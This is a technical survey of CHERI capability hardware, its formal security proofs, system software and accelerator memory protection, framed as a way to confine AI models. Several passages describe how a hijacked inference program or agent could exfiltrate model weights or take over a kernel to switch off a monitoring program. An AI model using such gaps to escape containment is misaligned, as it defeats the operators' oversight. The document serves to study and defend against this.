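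Boebert imagined a trusted program that hands out capabilities under these rules. Alice, a program with low clearance, may read and write a memory segment named Low, and may write to a segment named High. Bob, a program with high clearance, may read and write High, and may read Low. Alice stores a copy of her write capability for Low in Low itself. Bob reads Low, as the rules allow, and obtains the capability. He can now copy secrets from High into Low, where Alice can read them.

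Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data, and nearly all capability systems separate the two. The trusted program can let Bob read data from Low and let Alice write data to High without letting capabilities through in either case. On CHERI, Bob would then get only an untagged copy of Alice's capability.

Boebert's argument does hold for systems such as Amoeba, in which a capability is only a string of bits that any program can copy. (AgentCap's signed tokens are strings of bits too, so it helps that they expire quickly.)

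Miller and Shapiro gave another reply in *Paradigm Regained*, using software instead of separate permissions. They put a tiny trusted program between Alice and Bob that stores one number, which Alice can set and Bob can read. The program accepts only numbers, so no capability gets through in either direction. Someone looking only at a graph of who holds which capabilities would conclude that Alice might be able to pass one to Bob. They would have to read the program's code to see that she can't. Boebert wrote in 2003 that his own paper was "no more than an offhand remark".

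### The EROS proof

Defeating one attack does not rule out others. Ruling them all out requires modeling every action a program can take and showing that no sequence of actions lets information out. Jonathan Shapiro, a co-author of both replies to Boebert, and Sam Weber did this in 2000 for EROS, an operating system in which programs act only through capabilities.

EROS deals with Lampson's original situation, in which a customer wants to run a program from a developer they do not trust. The developer gives the program and its starting capabilities to the constructor, a system service that *The EROS Constructor* (Shapiro 2005) describes as the basic mechanism for creating processes in EROS. The customer then asks the constructor to start a copy of the program. In an exchange with Brunswick (2005), Shapiro added that the system can determine at that point whether the new program will be confined,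 and can report the result to the customer.

The constructor checks a program's starting capabilities without analyzing its code. It accepts a capability that gives the program no way to change anything outside itself, or one that leads to another constructor whose programs pass the same test. The customer can also approve exceptions, such as access to a printer. Ordinary read-only access does not pass, because a program might find a more powerful capability stored in read-only memory. EROS therefore has "weak" capabilities. According to the lecture notes for UNSW's *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002), any capability that a program fetches through a weak one becomes read-only and weak.

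Shapiro and Weber proved that a program that passes these checks cannot send information out, except through capabilities that the customer approved or supplied. Their proof assumes that the kernel follows their model, and it does not cover timing. They wrote the proof by hand, and Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues report in *Rigorous engineering for hardware security* that Doerrie found flaws in it and gave a machine-checked proof of confinement in a 2015 thesis. Shapiro and Weber modelled an idealised system far simpler than a real processor, so a handwritten proof about CHERI would be more likely to contain a similar mistake.

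### The theorem for CHERI-MIPS

In 2020, Nienhuis and colleagues published a proof for CHERI-MIPS, the original version of CHERI. They checked it with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof used the processor's complete specification, about 7,000 lines long, rather than a simplified version. The CHERI team also used this specification to generate an emulator that could start FreeBSD.

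Write R(s) for the reachable set when the machine is in state s. If any run of ordinary instructions takes the machine from state s to state s′, then

R(s′) ⊆ R(s)

After an ordinary run, a program can reach only capabilities that it could already reach before the run. A run is ordinary if no instruction in it traps or passes control to another compartment. The result also requires that the program cannot reach the permission that controls the processor's system registers. Under these conditions, a program can change memory only if it can reach a capability with permission to store there.

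CHERI-MIPS has about 180 instructions. The team sorted their effects into nine kinds of action, such as loading data, narrowing a capability or unsealing one. They proved what authority each action needs and what it can change, and showed that any processor that obeys these rules must satisfy the formula. The proof is 33,000 lines long, nearly half of them generated automatically, and took about three person-years.

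The informal argument for the formula takes only a paragraph, but it assumes that every instruction follows the rules, and several did not. One group of store instructions could write a byte past the end of the permitted region. Another instruction loaded data without checking for permission to load. The instruction for making sealed calls exposed the code capability it was supposed to protect, so a caller could have used the service's code in unintended ways. Any one of these mistakes might have been enough for an attacker, and the CHERI team had already considered the design reasonably mature.

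The team's written description of CHERI's guarantees also contained an error. One property, about a trusted monitor that supervises other programs, implied that the monitor would lose access to its own memory whenever it took control. The processor did not behave that way, and should not have, but the mistake had remained in the documentation alongside an informal proof.

### Morello and compressed bounds

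Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues proved the same formula for Arm's CHERI design in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (2022). Arm's specification has 62,000 lines, roughly ten times as many as the CHERI-MIPS specification. Two people did the main proof in about 24 person-months. They kept up with weekly changes to the design, so Arm could fix the errors they found before finishing it. For example, one instruction could fill memory with zeros without checking for a capability. An attacker could have used it to erase data belonging to other compartments.

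The hardest part of the proof concerned compressed bounds, which the CHERI-MIPS proof had avoided by using larger capabilities. Rounding can leave a narrowed capability slightly wider than the program asked for, and Bauereiss and colleagues had to prove that it is never wider than the original. Suppose the original capability has bounds at multiples of 16 bytes, and the new one needs bounds at multiples of 8. Every multiple of 16 is also a multiple of 8, so rounding outwards to the nearest multiple of 8 cannot go past the original bounds.

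The general argument works the same way. The processor always picks the finest spacing that can cover the requested region. The original capability also covers that region, so its spacing is at least as coarse, and its bounds already lie on the new capability's grid. Bauereiss and colleagues used a separate automatic solver for part of this argument, and Isabelle accepted its answers without rechecking them.

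The Morello theorem has conditions that an operator would need to check:

- No external debugger is active, because a debugger can get around the capability rules.
- Software has disabled Morello's experimental instructions for setting validity tags, which can turn arbitrary bits into a capability.
- The page tables stay the same during the run, because a change could make an old capability refer to different memory.
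- The program runs on a single core. Bauereiss and colleagues expect the result to extend to several cores, but did not prove it.

None of these conditions looks unreasonable, but the first two deserve attention on a machine that holds a dangerous model. If somebody left a debugging connection active after testing, the theorem might not apply to that machine.

### When control passes to another compartment

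Both proofs cover execution only until control passes to code with different authority. When the inference program in the earlier example calls its output service, the formula no longer applies, because the service can use a capability for the network card that the program lacks.

When the service returns, an analyst can apply the theorem again, but must start from a new reachable set, which is whatever the program can reach from its registers and memory at that moment. If the service failed to clear the register that holds its network capability, the new set includes the network card. The inference program could then send any data over the network without going through the service, even though each separate run of instructions would still satisfy the formula.

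(The Morello theorem does cover a sealed call if the program could already reach the unsealed version, since such a call adds no authority.)

Nienhuis and colleagues also proved an isolation result that holds until a compartment gives up control. Suppose an operator starts a compartment with capabilities only for its own memory and no right to unseal capabilities that belong to other code. The compartment can then give up control only through an exception handler or an entry point it was given, and all other memory is unchanged when it does. This is close to what an operator wants from a sandbox, but what happens next depends on the handler or service, and proving anything about that requires examining its code.

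### Known code beside unknown code

Cerise, a method developed by Aïna Linn Georges and colleagues, lets researchers reason about trusted and untrusted code together. The thesis *Formal Reasoning about Hardware Capability Architectures* explains its central idea, a "universal contract" for untrusted code, which states the most that any program could do with the capabilities it holds. Researchers verify the trusted code line by line and apply the contract to the untrusted code, without having to know what the untrusted code contains.

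One example in the thesis is a counter that keeps its value in private memory. Other programs can call the counter but have no capability for the value itself. A proof about the counter's few instructions is therefore enough to show that the value stays correct, whatever the callers do.

An operator could use a counter like this to limit leaks. In the earlier example, a hijacked inference program could send out the whole model through the output service, 4 KiB at a time. If the service stopped after 1,000 calls, at most about 4 megabytes could leave through it. A Cerise-style proof would show that no program could reset or bypass the counter, but not whether those 4 megabytes contained genuine answers or pieces of the model.

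The main weakness of this work is that it uses simplified machines. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) applies the method to MinimalCaps, a small machine built for the purpose, in which every word is either an integer or a capability. *Cerisier* (2026) extends the reasoning to attestation, in which a machine proves to a remote party which program it is running. Attestation could give a regulator or customer evidence that an AI operator is running the agreed supervisor.

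Nienhuis and colleagues thought that an earlier result of this kind, by Skorstengaard and colleagues, was stronger than their own, and that researchers should ideally combine the two approaches. In 2022, Bauereiss and colleagues wrote that the necessary techniques had not yet scaled to full processor architectures. An operator of a real CHERI processor therefore has a theorem about the untrusted program, but usually has to rely on review and testing for the service that program calls.

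### What seL4 adds

The CHERI theorems cover execution only until a program traps into the operating system. The proofs for seL4, the small kernel that Mickens and colleagues took as a model for Guillotine's hypervisor, cover what the kernel does next. seL4 stores capabilities in its own memory, where programs cannot alter them, and uses ordinary page tables to separate programs. A program must present a suitable capability with every request to the kernel.

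*seL4 enforces integrity* gives machine-checked proofs of integrity, which means that a program cannot change information without authority to write it, and authority confinement, which means that a program cannot spread authority to others without explicit authority to do so. An earlier proof showed that the kernel's C code meets its specification, so both properties hold for the code as well as for a model of it.

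In 2013, Murray and colleagues added a proof about information flow, showing that when seL4 is set up to divide a machine into fixed partitions, one partition can learn another's secrets only through channels that the owner's policy permits. The proof covers Lampson's storage channels, including shared records inside the kernel that nobody meant to use for communication, but it does not cover timing channels.

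These results are the strongest in the field for an operating system, but they depend on whoever writes the policy. If the policy gives an agent access to the company's backups, seL4 will allow it. Even a good policy can go wrong when somebody translates it into thousands of individual grants. The thesis *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel* presents a program that does this translation. It reads a formal description of the intended system, creates the components, connects them and hands out their capabilities. The program also has a machine-checked proof, so the operator has to check only the description.

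seL4 separates whole programs but not the parts inside one, as CHERI can, so a port of seL4 to CHERI is attractive. But the existing proofs would not automatically carry over to it.

### From the instruction set to the circuits

Even a flawless instruction set cannot guarantee confinement if the chip implements it incorrectly. Nienhuis and colleagues found that some CHERI-MIPS loads could read memory without permission, and the hardware design had the same error. Processors also contain circuits that the instruction set does not describe, such as pipelines, which work on several instructions at once. A mistake there could let one instruction use the result of a check meant for another.

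Engineers can look for such mistakes with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a design can reach. If the number of states is finite, the search always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but it takes a great deal of computation (Rosemeyer, 2025). Researchers have therefore mostly verified small processors. In *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers* (2021), Gao and Melham presented what they called the first extensive verification of a CHERI processor.

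Much of the later work concerns CHERIoT-Ibex, a processor for small embedded devices. *VeriCHERI* (2024) checks its circuit design directly against security goals, using a commercial model checker on a workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory. Among other results, it proves a form of monotonicity for the circuits, the counterpart of the rule that Nienhuis and colleagues proved for an instruction set.

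*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) instead compares the circuits with the official specification. Starting from the same state, the processor must produce the same sequence of memory reads and writes as the specification. This is valuable because it extends proofs about the specification to the circuits. If the specification keeps programs within their reachable sets, circuits that match it do too.

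*Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) sets out a plan to extend this chain to the software, combining a proven CHERIoT processor with a proven operating system, program loader and updater. Programs could then keep secrets from one another, and from the rest of the software on the chip, without encrypting them. Vijayaraghavan argues that encryption inside a chip is unnecessary if a proof already guarantees confidentiality, and insufficient because a malicious platform can still overwrite data it cannot read. The slides present this as work in progress, and operators cannot yet buy the complete system.

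Proofs have also begun to cover speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they should run. In *SCHERI* (2026), each capability carries a security label as well as its bounds and permissions, and any capability derived from it must keep the same label. The guarantee applies under the constant-time policy, which forbids secrets from affecting the order of instructions or the addresses they use, so it rules out only some timing leaks.

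Nobody appears to have published a comparable proof for the circuits of a CHERI processor that could serve a large model. Morello comes closest to a server processor, but Bauereiss and colleagues did not try to verify its circuits because they thought it would be extremely difficult. Instead, they used the specification to generate tests, which Arm ran before manufacturing the chip. An inference program on Morello would therefore rely on a proof about the rules and on tests of the circuits that enforce them.

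A small verified processor could still be useful in a large AI system. For example, it could run the output service and be the only part connected to the network. The operator would then have a proof for the component that controls what leaves the system, even though the model ran on unverified hardware. But that component would have to handle all the model's outgoing traffic, which might be too much for a chip designed for household devices.

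The table sets out what each proof covers. All of them also assume that the manufactured hardware matches its design.

| Proof | Object | Property | Other assumptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EROS (Shapiro and Weber) | An idealised capability operating system | A new program can send information out only through approved capabilities | Correct kernel and starting checks; no timing |
| CHERI-MIPS (Nienhuis and colleagues) | The complete instruction set | The reachable set cannot grow before control passes to other code | Correct circuits; confinement also needs correct initial grants; one core; no timing |
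| Morello (Bauereiss and colleagues) | Arm's complete instruction-set specification | The same | As above, plus fixed page tables, no debugger and no tag-setting instructions |
| Cerise | A simplified capability machine | Trusted code keeps its guarantees beside any untrusted code | Correct initial grants; a proof of the trusted code; no timing |
| seL4 integrity (*seL4 enforces integrity*) | The kernel's C code | Programs cannot write data or spread authority without permission | Correct processor and access policy; no timing |
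| seL4 information flow (Murray and colleagues) | The kernel's C code, with fixed partitions | Information crosses between partitions only where the policy permits | Correct processor and policy; no timing |
| *VeriCHERI* | The CHERIoT-Ibex circuit design | The circuits enforce capability protection | Correct initial grants and trusted system software |
| CHERIoT-Ibex correctness (2025) | The same circuit design | Reads and writes to memory match the specification | A secure specification; correct initial grants for confinement; no timing |
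| *SCHERI* | CHERI with speculative execution | Speculation does not leak secrets under the constant-time policy | Programs follow the policy; other timing leaks remain |

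## Whether system software keeps the boundaries intact

The proofs about CHERI assume that each program started with the right capabilities. The processor cannot check this because it has no record of what the operator wanted. If the system software gives an image decoder a capability for a model's weights, the processor will let the decoder read them. Confinement therefore depends on the kernel, the memory allocator and the loader (which places a program in memory and connects it to its libraries) as well as the chip. Mickens and colleagues would keep the supervising software on separate processors, out of the model's reach. Researchers who build capability systems mostly try to shrink the trusted software or design programs that don't have to trust the operating system.

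### Dividing the root capability

A CHERI machine starts with a root authority, which Carl Shaw of the chip designer Codasip called the "infinite cap" in a talk reported by Edge (2025) in *CHERI with a Linux on top*. Several layers of software then divide up this authority.

| Software | What it can reach | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | All of memory | What the kernel gets |
| Kernel | Nearly all of memory | Which pages each process gets, and which memory each address refers to |
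| Loader | One whole process | Which capabilities each library or compartment starts with |
| Allocator | All the memory a process requests while running | The bounds of each block, and when another part of the program may reuse it |
| Code added by the compiler | Whatever the current function can reach | The bounds of each array and local variable |

A program file cannot contain a valid capability because files hold only ordinary data, without tags. The compiler therefore adds a list to the file with an entry for every pointer the program needs at startup, giving the pointer's place in memory and the location and size of the object it refers to. The loader derives a capability for each entry from a much broader one and writes it into place. Because it needs that broad capability, a flaw in the loader can expose the whole process.

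### One capability too many

In the earlier example, a careful operator put the image decoder in its own compartment, with access only to a 4 KiB buffer. Suppose the decoder now requests another 4 KiB, and the allocator returns an uncleared block that the main inference program used earlier. The block has room for 256 capabilities, and it still contains a copy of the capability for the weights.

The decoder's reachable set should have grown from 4 KiB to 8 KiB, but it now also includes the 8 GiB of weights. An attacker who takes over the decoder can read the whole model. No instruction has violated the capability rules, and the theorem about reachable sets still holds, but for this larger set. The damage depends on what the memory covered by the stray capability contains. The weights are plain numbers, not capabilities, so the decoder can't use them to reach more memory. If the stray capability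 had covered a table of other capabilities, the decoder could have used those too.

This kind of mistake does less harm between separate processes. An ordinary pointer that ends up in another process is harmless, because the same number refers to different memory there, or to none. CHERI compartments gain much of their speed by sharing one set of addresses, so a leaked capability works in whichever compartment receives it.

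Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, found that hostile code could bypass the compartments inside a process on both operating systems while the hardware worked as designed. They attribute this to the system software rather than the CHERI architecture. They recommend sealing the references that system software gives to programs, clearing memory before reuse, giving untrusted code its own allocator, and enabling protections that CheriBSD already has.

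Engineers can make all of these repairs without changing the chip, which supports the view that the design is sound. But a later change to a loader or an allocator could introduce a similar mistake, and nobody appears to have proved either system's loader or allocator correct. For now, an operator would be wise to run agent-written code in a separate process and treat compartments as an extra layer inside it, although this gives up some of CHERI's speed advantage.

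### Withdrawing a capability

Clearing memory before reuse keeps the new owner from receiving the old owner's capabilities, but the old owner may still hold a capability for the memory it gave back. Suppose the decoder works on one customer's request, the program frees the buffer, and the allocator reuses the same 4 KiB for another customer. The decoder's old capability still has a valid tag, and its bounds still match the buffer, so the decoder can read the second customer's request. Preventing this is called temporal safety.

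Older capability machines could withdraw access easily because each use of a capability went through a central table. Deleting one entry disabled every copy. These lookups made memory access slow, so CHERI's designers left the table out. CHERI software has to find and cancel each copy instead. CheriBSD does this with a system called Cornucopia, which works in four steps:

1. When a program frees a block, the allocator marks it in a bitmap and puts it in quarantine instead of reusing it.
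2. When the quarantine reaches a set size, such as a quarter of the program's allocated memory, the kernel starts a revocation sweep.
3. The sweep searches the program's memory and registers for words with a validity tag. If a capability refers to a quarantined block, the sweep clears its tag.
4. The allocator can then reuse the blocks, because no valid capability for them remains.

The validity tags make the search exact because they mark which values are valid pointers. On an ordinary processor, a number in memory can look identical to a pointer.

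The first version of Cornucopia had to pause the program at the end of each sweep to check registers, recently changed pages and any capabilities the kernel was holding for it. The current version lets the program keep running. If the program tries to load a capability from a page the sweep has not reached, the processor traps and the kernel checks that page first.

An old capability still works until the next sweep. In the example, the decoder could keep reading the first customer's request until then, but not the second customer's, because the memory cannot be reused until the sweep has finished. For *PICASSO*, Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues (2026) ran a standard set of faulty programs on CheriBSD. With its default settings, Cornucopia missed every use of freed memory. It caught them all when it swept after every free, but that was too slow to be practical.

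### Numbering allocations with PICASSO and FRESCO

PICASSO brings back a small part of the old central table. Each allocation gets a number, called a colour, which the hardware stores in the capability's object-type field. Every copy of the capability carries the same colour. A separate table has one bit per colour to show whether the allocation is still in use, and the processor checks that bit at each load or store. When the program frees the allocation, the allocator changes the bit, and every copy stops working at the same time. The allocator can reuse the memory immediately, without a quarantine.

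The colours are 21 bits long, so a program has about 2.1 million of them. At one bit per colour, the table takes 256 KiB. When colours run low, the system must still sweep memory to clear out old capabilities before reusing their colours, but this happens much less often. In a network simulation that made 130 million allocations, Cornucopia swept memory 2,792 times and slowed the program by 268%, while PICASSO swept it 76 times and slowed the program by 38%. PICASSO also caught all 1,385 faulty programs in the test set, with no false alarms. Unlike one of Arm's 16 memory tags, a PICASSO colour never refers to two allocations at once.

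PICASSO does not protect the stack, where each function keeps its local variables. When a function returns, the next one reuses its space, and a leftover pointer to the old variables may now reach the new ones. *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) extends colours to the stack by giving a function call its own colour and cancelling it when the function returns.

Programs call functions so often that colouring every call would soon use up two million colours. FRESCO's compiler therefore looks for functions whose local pointers cannot outlive them, and leaves those uncoloured. In the network simulation, this cut the number of coloured calls from 7.3 billion to 4 million. FRESCO also divides memory into 4 MiB segments, each with its own two million colours, so the supply grows with the memory in use.

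The table compares all three designs with the same CHERI processor running without temporal safety.

| Measure | Cornucopia (CheriBSD) | PICASSO | FRESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Allocated memory, after the next sweep | Allocated memory, at once | Allocated memory and the stack, at once |
| Slowdown on standard test programs | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Extra memory on the same programs | 34% | 8% | 18% |
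| Slowdown of the SQLite database | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Fewer transactions per second, PostgreSQL database | 23.1% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Fewer requests per second, gRPC server | 15.6% | 2.9% | 16.7% |
| Delay that 99% of gRPC requests stay within | 3.7 times as long | 5% longer | 23% longer |

FRESCO does better than PICASSO on the standard programs, despite protecting more, mainly because it has a faster allocator. In the server tests, FRESCO handled fewer gRPC requests than Cornucopia but avoided Cornucopia's long delays.

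These tests ran on a reprogrammable chip with a single 25 MHz core, so each sweep took time away from the program. With a second core to do the sweeping, Cornucopia's slowdown on the standard programs fell to 8%. An inference program that loads its weights once and reuses fixed buffers would free little memory and rarely need a sweep under any of the designs. The databases and web servers that an agent uses as tools are more like the programs in the harder tests.

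PICASSO and FRESCO both assume an attacker who sends malicious input to a benign program. FRESCO also relies on the compiler to add and cancel the stack colours correctly, so an operator cannot assume the same protection for machine code that an agent has written itself. Buyers may have to wait for either design, because the draft RISC-V standard for CHERI supports sweeps like Cornucopia's but would need additions to support colours.

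### Operating systems that programs need not trust

All of these schemes trust the kernel. Esswood (2021), in *CheriOS*, instead designed an operating system in which each program treats the rest of the system, including the kernel, as hostile.

A program on CheriOS must trust the processor, the compiler that built it, and one small piece of system software, the nanokernel. The nanokernel has 2,625 instructions, compared with about 38,000 for seL4 on a RISC-V processor. The kernel still decides which program runs and how to divide up memory, but it must call the nanokernel to carry out those decisions, and the nanokernel rejects any request that would break a program's isolation. For example, when the kernel suspends a program, the nanokernel saves the program's registers where the kernel cannot read them.

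Programs get memory through what Esswood calls reservations. A reservation is the right to claim a range of memory, but not to read or write it. The kernel passes a reservation to a program, which exchanges it at the nanokernel for an ordinary capability. The nanokernel exchanges each reservation only once and ensures that no other capability for that memory exists. Any copy of the reservation the kernel kept is then useless, so the program can store secrets in memory that came from a kernel it does not trust.

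A second mechanism, called a foundation, lets programs identify one another. The nanokernel computes a fingerprint of a program's starting contents and lets the program sign capabilities under that identity. A program that receives a signed capability can check which program signed it, even if the capability arrived through a hostile kernel.

Esswood ran the web server NGINX on CheriOS and on a CHERI version of FreeBSD. It was three to six times faster on CheriOS, partly because compartments could share data without copying it. This shows that a system designed to distrust its kernel need not be slow. However, the comparison used a small experimental processor, and CheriOS lacks much of FreeBSD's functionality, so the gain may not be the same on large servers.

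CheriOS does not guarantee that a program will keep running, because a hostile kernel can stop scheduling it or deny it services. An operator might welcome this for the model, but not for the program that monitors the model. An agent that took over the kernel could switch off the monitor without reading the monitor's memory.

*PRISM* (Gülmez, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) protects selected parts of an application while keeping a conventional operating system. It puts each part in an enclave, a region of memory that even the kernel cannot read. When an application requests an enclave, the kernel sets aside a block of memory, and a small monitor running in a more privileged processor mode assigns the block an identifying number called a hue. The monitor also records a fingerprint of the block's contents, which a remote party can later check, and enters the hue and the block's physical location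 in a hardware table.

The processor then allows access to the block only through capabilities with the same hue. Like Loki, it checks the physical address, so a corrupt kernel cannot reach the block by changing the page tables. PRISM also avoids a sweep when it creates an enclave, because capabilities without the hue immediately stop working on that memory.

A database ran 6–15% slower inside a PRISM enclave, compared with 67–81% slower in the same tests under SGX, Intel's enclave system for ordinary processors. PRISM added about 16% to the processor's logic circuits, and creating an enclave took 15 to 17 seconds on the 25 MHz prototype. The prototype limits each enclave to 64 megabytes, enough for a set of access keys or a small monitoring program but far too little for a large model's weights. The design does not try to prevent timing leaks or physical attacks, or to stop the kernel from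 blocking an enclave from running.

Enclaves protect only partly against a compromised kernel. Suppose the output service from the earlier example runs in an enclave, and an agent takes over the kernel. The agent cannot read the service's keys or change its rules. But if the kernel can command the network card, the agent can bypass the service and send data directly. CheriOS may limit this risk better, because Esswood gave its kernel as few capabilities as possible.

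### CHERI-seL4 and CHERI on Linux

Another approach is to use a kernel that people have good reason to trust, such as seL4. In July 2025, the CHERI Alliance released CHERI-seL4, a prototype that combines seL4's separation between programs with CHERI's protection inside them. An operator can put old C programs, C programs recompiled for CHERI, and Rust programs in separate domains under a fixed security policy. The larger aim, according to the University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4* page, is memory safety at every level from the kernel to the applications.

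The combined kernel has no proof yet. The project listing *seL4* describes it as experimental and "currently not formally verified", and the seL4 Foundation has not endorsed it. Almatary (2025), one of the kernel's developers, confirmed on the seL4 mailing list that it is a modified version of seL4 and that the team had submitted the changes to the main project. The changes are small, and the kernel is unchanged when CHERI support is off, which should make any future verification easier.

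The developers disagree about how much of the software above the kernel can practically be verified. Almatary argued that verifying a large, changing operating system on top of seL4 is impractical, so hardware should protect the unverified parts. Gernot Heiser (2025), whose group at UNSW works on verifying such systems, called this "a somewhat courageous statement" and replied that high-assurance operating systems do not change quickly. He agreed that protection inside a program is useful. An operator who wants to confine an AI system in the near future has more reason to agree with Almatary, because the inference software changes constantly even if the operating system does not.

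Most AI servers run Linux, where the work started later. Edge reports that in August 2025 developers got version 6.16 of the kernel running with a capability for every pointer. The older Morello version kept most of the kernel's pointers as plain numbers. Shaw said the team had only just begun on compartments and would start with libraries outside the kernel, where CheriBSD offers a model to follow. Compartments inside the kernel are harder because kernel modules need access to so much of the rest of the kernel. Still, according to an analysis Shaw cited, memory safety or compartments could have mitigated 87% of the high-severity Linux kernel flaws in 2022.

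### The work of adapting software

Getting a program to run on CHERI usually takes few changes. Developers moved the KDE desktop to Morello by changing 0.02% of its code. Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, describes a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in which 15 teams spent up to a year moving defence-related software to Morello. One team added 10 lines and changed 39 in a library of 216,650 lines, also about 0.02%.

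These figures understate the work, because finding the right 39 lines can take a long time. One widely used build tool, for example, used pointer size to determine whether a machine was 32-bit or 64-bit, a method that did not work with CHERI's 128-bit pointers. One team could not install a Python package because nobody had ported NumPy and SciPy to CheriBSD. Much machine-learning software needs both. Many teams had to scale back their plans.

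Performance was adequate for an experimental board, but the throughput of one popular framework for calls between programs was sometimes 35% lower. Faily also lists slower machine-learning inference, without giving a figure, and could not tell how much of the slowdown came from CHERI and how much from Morello's design. The teams also found that CHERI's compilers and debuggers caught memory errors that other tools missed.

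The teams had more trouble with compartments than with recompiling. They could not find good instructions or realistic examples, and people at a project meeting disagreed about what "compartment" meant. When a program crashed inside a compartment, the debugger could not show which line of code was responsible. Faily warns that badly designed compartments could leak information through shared data, and that some default compiler settings favour compatibility over security. This fits what Guzairov and colleagues found. A compiler can work out the bounds of an array from the program's code, but a person has to decide which compartment should hold which capability.

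Specialists can split software into compartments effectively. In *Enabling Security on the Edge*, Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues (2025) put an application in one compartment on Morello and its network software in another. They changed 152 lines of the main networking library, just under 1%, and the application still used the full speed of a one-gigabit connection. Each call to send data took about 200 nanoseconds longer. When two applications shared the network software, a call took about 19,000 nanoseconds longer because each had to wait for the other to release a lock, but together they still used the full connection.

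An inference program that made 500 of the 200-nanosecond calls per token would spend 0.1 milliseconds on them, compared with the 13 milliseconds estimated earlier for requests to a separate host core. Checking each call's contents would add time in either design.

This faster design requires more trust in shared software. A supervising program called the Intravisor hands out the capabilities and can access every compartment's memory, so an attacker who took it over would control all the compartments. Ferraro and colleagues also left most pointers inside each compartment as plain numbers, so a bug in the network software could still corrupt any of that compartment's own data, although it could not reach the application.

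## Accelerators, drivers and peripherals

The capability rules in the previous sections apply only to instructions that run on the CPU, not on the GPUs that do most of a large model's arithmetic. Even if an operator divides the inference program into compartments perfectly, a GPU could still copy one customer's request into another customer's answer.

Most published work on extending CHERI to accelerators comes from CAPcelerate, a £1.2 million British research project, so people who work on CHERI produced most of the evidence. Researchers at NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs for AI, have published a competing design.

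### Direct memory access

A network card copies packets into memory itself, because copying them would take up most of the CPU's time. The driver writes an address and a length into the card's control registers, and the card interrupts the CPU when it finishes copying. This is called direct memory access (DMA). GPUs use it to fetch inputs and weights from the CPU's memory and to return results.

Without further protection, a device can reach any address this way. A driver that supplies the wrong address, or a hostile program running on an accelerator, could overwrite the operating system. Many small embedded chips have no defence against this. Servers have an IOMMU, which works much like the page tables for ordinary programs. The operating system lists the pages each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks access to all others.

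Each entry in that list covers a whole page, normally 4,096 bytes, so a device with access to one buffer also has access to any other buffer on the same page. The operating system can give every buffer its own pages, but this wastes memory when buffers are small and uses many entries when they are large. Some small chips have checkers that are precise to the byte, but these compare each access with every permitted region at once, which takes so much circuitry that they usually handle fewer than 20 regions.

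An IOMMU can also fail to block unauthorized memory access. Stark, Markettos and Moore's *How Flexible is CXL's Memory Protection?* cites attacks in which malicious hardware plugged into an external port read sensitive memory meant for other devices, even with the IOMMU switched on.

On a capability machine, sharing a page with a device carries an extra risk because the device may be able to overwrite capabilities stored there. The inference program in the earlier example had a 4 KiB request buffer at 0x20000, exactly one page, and saved a copy of its capability for the weights in that buffer, at 0x20100. Suppose the operator adds a small accelerator to decode requests and wants it to use only the first 256 bytes of the buffer. The IOMMU can grant access only to whole pages, so the accelerator can also overwrite the saved capability.

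When the CPU overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, it clears the validity tag. If the accelerator's writes left the tag set, the accelerator could change the capability's bounds and permissions, and the CPU would accept the result as genuine, even if it covered all of memory. A single write of this kind would break the guarantee that a program's reachable set cannot grow, because the argument for that guarantee considers only the CPU's own instructions.

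Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, note that Arm's Morello avoids this by preventing accelerators from writing valid capabilities. The decoder in the example could not forge a capability, but it could still destroy the saved one, which might crash the inference program, and it could read or corrupt anything else on the page.

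### CapChecker

Cheng and colleagues designed CapChecker to check an accelerator's memory accesses as precisely as CHERI checks the CPU's, without redesigning the accelerator. CapChecker is a circuit between the accelerator and memory that holds a table of up to 256 capabilities.

Before a task starts, the driver allocates the task's buffers and sends a capability for each one to CapChecker over a connection that the accelerator cannot use. CapChecker rejects any capability without a valid tag, so a program cannot forge one. When the accelerator requests memory access, CapChecker finds the capability for that task and buffer, checks its bounds and permissions, and passes the request to memory or blocks it and reports the fault. Any write it allows clears the tags on the memory it changes. After the task, the driver removes the capabilities from CapChecker's table.

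| Protection | The decoder writes at 0x200FF | The decoder writes at 0x20100 |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU, on a machine where device writes leave tags set | Succeeds | Can forge a capability |
| IOMMU, on a machine where device writes clear tags | Succeeds | Destroys the saved capability |
| CapChecker, with a capability for 256 bytes | Succeeds | Blocked |

CapChecker's precision depends on how the accelerator connects to memory. A circuit that multiplies two matrices might have a separate connection for each input and for the result, so CapChecker can identify which buffer each request is for and apply the right capability. Other accelerators send all requests through one connection. For these, the driver puts a buffer number in the top eight bits of each address, but a program that can produce arbitrary addresses on the accelerator may be able to change that number. It could then reach the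 task's other buffers, though not those of another task.

Cheng and colleagues tested CapChecker on a reprogrammable chip with accelerators for 19 small programs. CapChecker slowed the programs by 1.4% on average, and most by less than 5%. One very short program went from 3,863 clock cycles to 5,020, an increase of 30%. CapChecker added about 15% to the circuitry, although a simple accelerator would need a much smaller table. They also found that particular inputs caused buffer overflows in most of the accelerators, which suggests that CapChecker would catch ordinary bugs as well as attacks.

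One capability can cover a buffer of any size, which is useful for AI. Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes of weights would take nearly 200 million ordinary IOMMU entries, or about 386,000 with larger 2 MiB pages. CapChecker would need one entry if the weights were in one unbroken block.

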